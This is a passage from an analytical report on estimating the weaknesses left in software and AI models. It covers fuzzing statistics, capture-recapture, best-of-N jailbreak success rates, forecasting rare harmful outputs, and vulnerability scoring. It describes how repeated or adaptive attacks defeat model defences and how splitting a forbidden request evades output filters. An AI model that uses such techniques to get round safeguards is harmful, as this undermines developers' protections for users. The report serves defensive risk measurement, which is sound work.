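One objection to the fourth step is that Turing's idealised machine has unlimited memory, while a real computer has a fixed amount and could in principle be checked state by state. Spring replies that a program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,400,000,000 possible states, far too many to check. A program connected to a network can also keep receiving input indefinitely, which makes it more like Turing's machine.

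### What the argument leaves open

Spring's premises don't fully support his conclusion that any modern program in use has more vulnerabilities to find. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program has a flaw. For example, a program that prints the date and stops may have no flaws, and someone could prove that.

A system with a huge number of possible states doesn't necessarily have a huge number of weaknesses. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to test, but a short proof can cover them all. Spring accepts that such proofs help, but calculates that proving one statement about each kilobyte of memory would still leave about 10^1,000,000 combinations unchecked. All of those combinations could be harmless. He also mistakenly treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable". The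 programs that eventually finish can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even though no method can determine for every program whether it finishes.

Some of his own examples show that proof can work on real software. Microsoft uses mathematically verified code to read incoming messages in one networking component of Windows, which rules out many kinds of flaw there. In a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, engineers wrote parts of a helicopter's software in languages limited to make programs easier to prove correct.

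The practical case for Spring's advice is stronger than the theoretical one. Hardly anyone proves a whole operating system correct, and a proof that a program matches its design doesn't help if the design is wrong. An owner therefore can't rule out another vulnerability and should plan for one. But the owner still doesn't know that another exists, and even knowing that wouldn't show how long an attacker would need to find it. Spring leaves open whether defenders could make the search cost more than the result is worth, which matters more to most owners than whether the supply of vulnerabilities is infinite.

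### How often two people find the same flaw

If vulnerabilities were scarce, people searching separately should often find the same ones. The two main studies of this appeared in 2017 and disagree.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on data about more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the underlying vulnerabilities in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

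Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how many serious flaws two separate parties had reported to the software's maker.

| Software | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The gap is widest over short periods. Within three months, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. Both rates are at least ten times Ablon and Bogart's 90-day rate.

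Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues counted any case where two parties found the same flaw, even if one was an outsider and the other was Google's own automatic fuzzing system. Ablon and Bogart counted only public discoveries of flaws that one skilled group already held. That group wanted flaws it could turn into working attacks, and probably used different methods from people who report bugs for a reward. Two people are also more likely to report the same flaw if it is easy to find. The security company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its customers received duplicate reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one grade lower.

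Both figures may be too low. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if it came before the patch and the finder reported it, and a criminal or spy would not report it. OpenSSL's records list only one discoverer for Heartbleed, although two teams found it within days of each other. Ablon and Bogart's data on how long exploits lasted also suggest a higher rate than their headline figure. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.5 years, which is equivalent to losing about 17% a year, although some may have ended because the finders disclosed the flaws themselves.

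Even an accurate rate would not settle the dispute because, as Ablon and Bogart point out, a small overlap could mean either that there are a great many vulnerabilities or that each one is very hard to find. Both studies also predate AI bug-finding. If attackers and defenders now run the same few models on the same code, they will probably find the same flaws more often, which would make each repair more valuable.

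### Kinds of flaw that can disappear

The best evidence that the supply can shrink comes from memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The buffer overflow in Unitree's G1 was one. Programmers must avoid these errors themselves in older languages such as C and C++, while memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them automatically.

Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities reported in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Less searching of Android overall could explain the lower count, but not the lower share. Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. It found that flaws are concentrated in new code and become rarer as code ages, as one would expect if code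 contained a limited number of flaws and people were gradually finding and fixing them.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent flaws unrelated to memory. Rust would not have prevented UniPwn, in which Unitree's robots ran a network name as a command, or the missing ownership check in Yarbo's cloud service. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* notes that Rust deals only with certain very common kinds of flaw, and that the company can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

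A design change can also remove a whole line of attack. Researchers had escaped several times from Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by altering basic objects that the browser's privileged code relied on. Mozilla froze those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. When it later used AI models to attack the browser, its logs showed that they tried this approach many times and failed each time, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

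### What AI bug-finding shows about the supply

Firefox is a good test because skilled people had searched it for weaknesses for two decades. Through 2025 Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month, according to figures Willison took from the company's chart. The count was 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. AI models found roughly four-fifths of the April total, including the 271 that Mythos Preview found for version 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, although an attacker would usually have to combine several bugs to take over a computer.

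In 2025 the older methods were missing many of the browser's flaws, although the steady count of about 20 a month made it look as if few were left. One of the newly found bugs was 20 years old, and another was in code that fuzzers had tested extensively. A low yield from one method is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from results like these. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* says the AI discoveries confirm that vulnerabilities are dense, and credits Spring with proving it. Mozilla wrote in April that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Its main reason is that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs Mythos Preview found, which suggests that better models won't uncover endless new kinds. Like Geer, Mozilla worries about machine-written code, which could become too complex for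 people to understand.

The numbers don't yet support either conclusion. Finding hundreds of bugs doesn't show how many remain. To see whether the supply was running out, Mozilla would have to search the same code repeatedly with the same model and report how many new bugs each pass found. Instead, the model, the software around it and the parts of the browser under examination all changed between February and April, when the published counts end. In May Mozilla said it had not yet exhausted the supply. Project Glasswing's totals kept rising until November, but they cover many projects, so they don't show whether repeated searches of the same code find fewer bugs. The curl maintainers rejected most of the reports they had assessed, which could mean that a well-studied program has few flaws left, or only that nobody had checked the reports properly beforehand.

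New code also keeps adding flaws. If developers add *r* flaws a month and searchers remove a share *q* of those present, the number settles at about

*r* / *q*.

If 20 new flaws appear each month and 10% of existing flaws are removed, about 200 remain. If better tools remove 50%, about 40 remain. The supply doesn't run out in either case, but an attacker has far fewer flaws to find in the second. Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox as developers make it, which should also reduce *r*, the number of new flaws. A robot maker that seldom checks its code or issues updates gets little of this benefit.

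### Why AI models are harder to repair

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines. A weakness in an AI model is a range of inputs that produce bad outputs, and no single line of code causes it. The developer can train the model to refuse one attack, but a reworded version may still work, and the training may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. In the 2026 red-team competition, participants kept finding successful attacks at a steady rate until the end.

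Theory gives some reason to expect this. Imagine that an image consists of *n* independent random numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve, and that a classifier gets a share *p* of images wrong. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of the bell curve below *x*. Then the share of images within distance *t* of one that the classifier gets wrong is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *t*).

If images were random and a classifier got 1% of them wrong, half of all images would be within a distance of 2.33 of an error. A typical image with 150,000 numbers would have a length of about 387, so an attacker would need to change it by only 0.6%. Cutting the error rate to one in a million would only double that distance. *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits of this kind. However, real images are far from random, and such small changes rarely fool people, so a much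 more robust classifier may be possible.

Developers can also prove that some attacks will fail. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used a classifier to label many noisy copies of each image and took the most common label. For 49% of the test images, they could guarantee with high statistical confidence that the answer would be correct despite any change up to a certain size. That limit was equivalent to altering one colour value in one pixel by half its range, far less than a sticker on a stop sign would change.

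*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) argues that if training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompts can still bring it back. The paper treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Suppose the bad part starts with odds of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. Twenty such sentences multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the two parts about equally likely. Real models may not behave like this mixture, and the result doesn't show how hard the right sentences are to find.

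Filters have limits too. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out that a user can divide a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers, so a filter that judges each answer separately has nothing to block. They also extend the reasoning behind Rice's theorem to show that no filter can always recognise forbidden content from its meaning. As with Spring's argument, this result rules out a perfect filter but not one that stops most attackers.

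These results concern attempts to judge what an input or output means, so they don't apply to safeguards such as CaMeL's policy checks, which use ordinary software to restrict what an agent can do.

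## Estimating what testing has missed

Nobody can list every weakness in a large system, so its owner has to decide how much testing is enough. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no acceptable level of remaining risk. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

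The statistical methods below can replace some of that guesswork with numbers. They treat tests as a sample and use the results to estimate what the tests missed.

### When testing finds nothing

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance *p* of failing each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

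(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1%.

Claude Opus 5's clean result in 129 browser scenarios puts an upper limit of 3/129, or about 2.3%, on its failure rate. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 23 times in 1,000 similar attacks. The true rate may be far lower, but 129 tests aren't enough to show it. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests, which a fuzzer can run in an hour but a human red team can't.

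The rule depends on random sampling. If the tester wrote all 129 scenarios around a few ideas, they contain less information than 129 independent draws, and the real limit is higher.

### Counting what appeared only once

The 3/*n* rule uses only the number of tests and the absence of failures. Tests also reveal how often new things are still turning up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to use this information while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. The Good-Turing estimator puts the discovery probability, the chance that the next test reveals something not seen before, at

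*f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of things seen exactly once in *n* tests.

For example, a tester runs 1,000 inputs and records the path each one takes through the program. If 12 paths appear exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is because any of the 1,000 inputs could equally well have come last, and the last input reveals a new path only if no other input took the same one, which is true of 12 of them.

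Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have yet to find. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Efron and Thisted treated each word in Shakespeare as a species and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in his known works. The estimator doesn't require knowing how many species exist or how common each one is. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a proof by Robbins that its average squared error is at most 1/*n* after *n* independent tests, so with 10,000 tests the typical error is at most about one percentage point.

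*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing. It treats each test input as an animal and the path the input takes through the program as its species. Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
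| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL normally shows only the time since the last new path. From that alone, the tester here would have concluded that the search was nearly over at 12 hours and productive at 24, when the opposite was true.

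The last row also uses *f*₂, the number of paths seen exactly twice. A standard formula from ecology estimates the total as the number found plus *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths and seen 70 of them twice, so the estimated total was

4,944 + 447² / (2 × 70) ≈ 6,371.

By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later figure is right, AFL had already found about 91% of the paths at 12 hours, rather than the 78% estimated at the time. The early estimate of the total was too high by a fair amount, which would encourage more testing.

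A new path rarely reveals a flaw, so the discovery probability is only an upper limit on the chance of finding a new flaw. AFL recorded no crashes all week, so for crashes alone the 3/*n* rule gives a tighter limit of about 1 in 42 million after 24 hours. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing, because it shows how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer is still discovering.

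Even a tiny chance of a crash per input can matter, because attackers can try many inputs. At the speed of Böhme's test, a fuzzer would trigger a one-in-a-billion crash about once a week on average. The week-long test of 973 million inputs had about a 38% chance of missing such a crash.

### How far the fuzzing estimates can be wrong

Rushby argued in 1992 that nobody can safely generalise from tested inputs to untested ones. An engineer can test a bridge at a few points because steel behaves similarly under similar loads, but a program can handle one input correctly and fail on a similar one. Böhme replies that the estimators need only a random sample and do not assume that similar inputs behave alike.

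A statistical estimate works well for predicting what random inputs will do, but an attacker doesn't have to choose inputs at random. For example, random inputs are very unlikely to pass a check for four particular bytes. The estimated chance of reaching the code behind that check by random testing would correctly be close to zero, but someone who read the source code could reach it on the first try.

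The estimates also cover only flaws that the testing software can recognise, such as those that cause a crash. Even for these flaws, the Good-Turing estimate can be too high or too low. It can be too high because one run of a program executes many pieces of code that tend to appear together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a large, rarely visited section. When the 100th run enters that section, the number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 runs gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1.

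Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. Three do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was one-fifth that of Good-Turing. A tester who waited for the Good-Turing figure to fall to an acceptable level would have wasted about seven times as much testing time as one who used theirs.

The estimate can be too low because modern fuzzers build on earlier successes, so the chance of reaching a particular flaw rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. The fuzzer might need to run for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety these estimators indicate.

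In the libjpeg-turbo test, the fuzzer AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL had found a way into a new part of the program. For security, understating the risk is worse than overstating it, because overstating it mainly wastes computer time.

### Comparing what two teams found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Eick and colleagues brought this method, called capture and recapture, to software inspection by treating the defects each inspector found as one catch, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

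Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in a program and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 20 flaws are 40% of the total, which must be about

30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

Together the teams found 38 different flaws, so about 12 of the estimated 50 remain undiscovered. The numbers are small, so the estimate is rough. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of 49, with a 95% margin of error of about 12.

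The calculation assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first team found it. That is rarely true, because some flaws are easier to find than others and people with similar training look in similar places. The program might have 200 flaws, including 50 of kinds that both teams know how to look for and 150 of kinds that neither would recognise. If one team finds 60% of the familiar flaws and the other finds 40%, they will again find about 30 and 20, with 12 in common. The formula will still estimate a total of 50 flaws, which would leave 12 unfound, when 162 actually remain.

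Searchers with opposite strengths cause the reverse error, an overestimate, because they share fewer findings than chance would predict. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI models with Snyk's code scanner, using the scanner's findings as the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the SQL injection flaws in the reference set but only 8% of the missing resource limits. If two tools each specialised in what the other missed, the formula would greatly overestimate the total.

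False reports inflate the estimate too. If 5 of the second team's 20 flaws were not real, the estimate would fall from 50 to about 38 (30 × 15 / 12). The curl maintainers rejected most of the AI-generated reports they had assessed, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

Spring doubts that the method works for fuzzing at all. One reason is that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. A common test is whether one repair would stop both, but people can disagree about whether changes to several lines are one repair or two. The answer affects the estimate, which would rise from 50 to 75 if the teams recognised only 8 of their 12 shared flaws as the same. His other reason is that fuzzing results are not independent.

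A long fuzzing search that has almost stopped finding new paths is good evidence that the same fuzzer will find few more, even if it is weak evidence about what other methods would find. Spring's objections to capture and recapture are strong, but he goes too far in concluding that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about what remains undiscovered.

Researchers can seldom check these estimates because nobody knows the true number of flaws. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the same method where the true number was known, using it to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that forwarded the logs, then compared the estimates with a complete record.

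In 269 of 277 usable runs, the 95% range contained the true number. Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 because of problems with the data, so the success rate is 90% if those count as failures. The result depended on combining the activity logs with a different kind of evidence, a record of the system's final state. With the activity logs alone, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, probably because the same interruptions affected both logs and made them miss the same actions. Two security teams that tend to miss the same flaws would have the same problem.

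Theodoro also simulated other kinds of missing data. When software matched records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier, the share of ranges that contained the truth fell from about 95% to 40% in one of the two environments. This supports Spring's concern about telling flaws apart. In another simulation, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final-state record could not show. The range contained the truth only 19% of the time but was barely wider, so a user who saw only the estimate would have had no warning that it was wrong.

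### Why repeated attempts are not independent

Testers of AI models usually count successful attempts instead of distinct flaws, so they need to know how the chance of success grows as an attacker keeps trying. About 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the 2026 red-team competition. If every attempt had that chance, independently of the others, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

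1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real targets vary in how vulnerable they are, however. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average is still 0.5%, but at least one of 200 attempts will almost certainly succeed in the weak scenario, and none will succeed in the others. An attacker who faces a randomly chosen scenario therefore succeeds about 10% of the time, rather than the 63% expected if every scenario had a 0.5% chance per attempt.

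Gray Swan's benchmark results for Opus 4.5 show a similar effect. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

Attempts by one person also resemble each other. If a model blocks a trick, it will probably block the same trick with a few words changed, so another try adds little to the chance of success. But an attacker who studies each refusal can improve, so later attempts become more likely to succeed. The simple formula can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low.

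Mistakes in judging the answers matter more as the number of attempts grows. The usual measure, ASR@N, is the share of targets that an attacker breaks at least once in *N* attempts. If an automated judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on about 63% of targets within 1,000 attempts.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, measured how much random variation in the judge's verdicts affects attack success rates. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge called the answer harmful ten times in a row, instead of once. The success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. When they set the judge to give its most likely verdict every time, the difference disappeared. That setting makes the results repeatable, but the judge can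 still make the same mistake each time. Some of the tests also used only ten prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Predicting success after many more attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method that allows for differences between targets, which are harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. In SABER, each target has its own fixed chance of success per attempt. These chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *α* and *β*.

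1. The tester makes *n* attempts on each request and counts the successes.
2. Software finds the values of *α* and *β* that best explain the counts. It allows for luck, so a request that resisted 100 attempts may still have a small chance of success.
3. The tester predicts the result of a larger number of attempts, *N*, from

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

The term 1 − ASR@n is the share of requests that the model still refused after *n* attempts. The last term is the fraction of those requests that it will still refuse after *N* attempts. A small *α* means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the share still refused shrinks slowly. A larger *α* makes the success rate rise faster under Feng and colleagues' formula, although they state the reverse at one point.

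Suppose attackers succeed on 20% of requests within 100 attempts, and *α* is 0.4. For 10,000 attempts, the formula gives

1 − 0.8 × (100/10,000)^0.4 ≈ 87%.

A tester who reported only the 20% would have greatly understated what a persistent attacker could do. The prediction is sensitive to *α*, since a value of 0.3 would give 80% and 0.5 would give 92%. The formula is also an approximation that works best when *β* is small. These numbers imply a *β* of about 134, and Feng and colleagues' correction for larger values lowers the prediction from 87% to about 82%.

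Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, using three automated attackers, two models and two judges. One attacker changed letters at random, another added text written by a specially trained model, and the third rewrote the request using a range of strategies. They used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000, then compared the predictions with the true figures.

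SABER's error averaged 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations, based on the individual results in the paper's main table, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which treated the success rate observed for each request as exact, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its error was large because it gave requests with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding. By the 3/*n* rule, such a request could succeed in up to 3% of attempts.

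These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini with one of the two judges.

| Attacker | True ASR@1000 | SABER's prediction | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random letter changes | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Rewritten requests | nearly 100% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

Random letter changes worked less often than added text on the first attempt but more often by the 15th, so a company that compared the attacks by a single attempt would misjudge which was the greater threat. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one case, Feng and colleagues predicted that an attacker would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests, and the true number was 484.

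This is good evidence that allowing for differences between targets improves predictions, but the test was fairly easy. The true ASR@1000 was at least 72% in every combination, so the results don't show how well SABER would work on a model that almost always resists. They also cover only a tenfold increase in attempts, while the 87% example covers a hundredfold increase. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high, though usually by only a few points.

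### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst results

A developer may also want to predict how badly a model will behave on the most dangerous of the many prompts it receives after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, measure the chance that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if that chance is one in a million. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

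The method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers and insurers use to estimate events such as once-in-a-century floods from shorter records. If the highest chance of causing a failure among *n* prompts is written as 10^(−*k*), then under Jones and colleagues' assumptions, each tenfold increase in *n* divides *k* by about the same number. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, *k* has halved from 8 to 4. Halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives a *k* of 2 for 10,000 prompts (a 1% chance) and 1 for 100,000 prompts (a 10% chance). A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no failures, yet the pattern would indicate a serious problem after release.

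Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to predict the highest chance that any one of 90,000 would succeed, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but a forecast of 1% could still mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across a wider range of tests, the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method, which fitted a curve to the ten worst prompts, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

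Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, because software can calculate that quickly. This measure misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test that used complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Popular models receive billions of requests a day, so a forecast for one of them would have to extend the pattern much further than anyone has checked. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) also applies extreme value theory, in this case to fuzzing. It uses the largest observed differences in a program's resource use to predict how large they could become, which helps a tester decide when to stop.

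### When the attacker changes

All these methods assume that future attackers will choose their attempts much as the testers did. A new technique breaks that assumption, and a larger sample doesn't help. Fixed attacks beat the defence MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but attackers who then adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time. If the 2% figure had come from 1,000 random tests, its margin of error would have been less than one percentage point, far too small to account for the difference.

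The SABER results show the same problem on a smaller scale. Changing the attacker raised GPT-4.1-mini's ASR@1000 from 75% to nearly 100%, a difference about 15 times the method's average error. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted values apply only to the chosen requests, attacker, model and judge.

Estimates for ordinary software have the same weakness. Mozilla's steady count of security fixes through 2025 was a reasonable guide to what its existing methods would find next, but not to what AI models would find in April 2026.

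Böhme, who defends statistical estimates, claims only that the discovery probability covers an attacker with no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. The estimate is still valuable because many attackers use public tools that a company can also run. It does not cover a state with better tools, or a criminal who buys a newer AI model next year.

Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the kind of prompt, and they accept that attackers may adapt. They suggest building test sets from recent use and tracking the highest chance of failure after release, so the forecast improves as new kinds of prompt arrive. This could give early warning of a technique that spreads gradually, but it would be much less useful against an attacker who needs only one success and keeps the technique secret until then.

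Testers can also search directly for the worst attack, as Nasr and colleagues did when they tailored attacks to each defence. This avoids relying on a sample of ordinary attempts. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search can overstate the risk by finding a prompt so unusual that nobody would ever use it, or understate it by missing a weakness outside the area searched.

An owner can at least include the possibility of a new technique in the estimate. Let *a* be the success rate of known attacks, *b* the success rate of a new technique and *q* the chance that an attacker has one. The overall success rate is

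(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*.

With *a* at 2%, *b* at 96% and *q* at 10%, this comes to about 11%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the new technique. Further testing with known attacks would make *a* more precise but would add almost no information about *q*. The owner has to estimate *q* from other evidence, such as how long similar defences lasted before somebody broke them. The owner should also repeat the tests whenever a new technique becomes public.

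## From remaining weaknesses to the chance and cost of a compromise

An attack success rate is not yet a risk. A flaw that works half the time matters little if nobody tries it, or if it leads to nothing valuable. To decide what to fix, insure or accept, an organisation also has to estimate how often attackers will try and what a success would cost. The simplest model multiplies the three:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × average loss per success.

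### A worked estimate

Suppose a robot maker expects 20 serious attempts a year on its cloud service, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one compromise in the year is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%.

If a compromise costs $1 million, the expected loss is 20 × 0.005 × $1 million, or $100,000 a year.

These inputs are guesses, so the company might give ranges instead. For example, it might be 90% sure that the number of attempts is between 5 and 80, and 90% sure that the chance of success is between 0.1% and 2.5%. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range, calculates the yearly chance of compromise and repeats this thousands of times. If the middle values are 20 and 0.5% and each input follows a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, 90% of the results fall between about 1% and 57%. Their average is 16%, not 10%, because the ranges extend further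 above the middle values than below them.

Losses are usually skewed as well. Suppose half of all compromises cost less than $1 million but one in 20 costs more than $20 million. If losses follow a lognormal curve, the average compromise then costs about $5.3 million, and the expected yearly loss rises to about $1.2 million, 12 times the original estimate, although none of the middle values has changed. Yet the company loses nothing in about 84% of simulated years and loses more than $20 million in roughly 1% of them.

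The standard form of this method is FAIR, or Factor Analysis of Information Risk. It defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss, according to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*. In FAIR, "vulnerability" means the chance that an attempt succeeds, rather than a weakness. An analyst chooses a loss scenario, gives ranges for the frequency and size of the losses, and runs the simulation. The result can be a full distribution, an average or the chance of exceeding a given loss, as The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) explains.

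The analyst can then model the effect of a defence. A $200,000-a-year safeguard that halved an attack's chance of success would save the robot maker about $600,000 a year on average. Under the original estimate it would save only $50,000 a year, so the company would turn it down.

### Ranking single vulnerabilities

FAIR does not help an engineer decide which of several thousand known flaws to patch first. Research cited in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), suggests that attackers have exploited about 5% of published vulnerabilities, while companies fix about 16% a month. Companies could therefore fix most of the dangerous ones quickly if they could identify them.

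The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The basic score describes the flaw itself and does not estimate how likely anyone is to exploit it. *Ties at the Top* (2026) also cites evidence that different evaluators score the same flaw inconsistently.

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each published flaw, the probability that security companies will see attackers exploit it within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model calculates these probabilities from several thousand inputs.

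CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities includes only those that have a fix or workaround and that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 entries in the catalogue and 4,599 in VulnCheck's broader list.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) compared these tools on 90 flaws that security companies had reported as exploited.

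| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of the 90 exploited flaws chosen | Share of chosen flaws that were among the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| EPSS of 8.8% or more | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| In CISA's catalogue | 86.7% | 74.3% |
| In the catalogue or EPSS of 8.8% or more, and CVSS of 7 or more | 85.6% | 9.1% |

The CVSS rule catches 81 of the 90 flaws but requires roughly 16,000 fixes, while the EPSS rule catches 44 with about 900. CISA's catalogue looks best, but it records attacks rather than forecasting them, and CISA may rely on the same reports that supplied the 90 test cases. *Ties at the Top* tests foresight more fairly by counting only flaws that CISA listed after the owner had to choose what to fix, but the listing date still doesn't show when the attacks began.

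*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA listed them, and only 8.3% had scored above 90%. An owner who patched only high-scoring flaws would miss most of these, but that doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation and 100 each have an 80% chance. If those forecasts are exactly right, attackers will exploit 200 of the low-scoring flaws and 80 of the high-scoring ones, so 71% of the exploited flaws will have had low scores.

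EPSS has a known error, however. Its designers left out past exploitation, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. Mell and Spring propose to correct this with a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which combines a flaw's past EPSS scores into a chance that somebody has already exploited it. If a flaw scored 5% in each of 12 successive 30-day periods, the basic calculation gives

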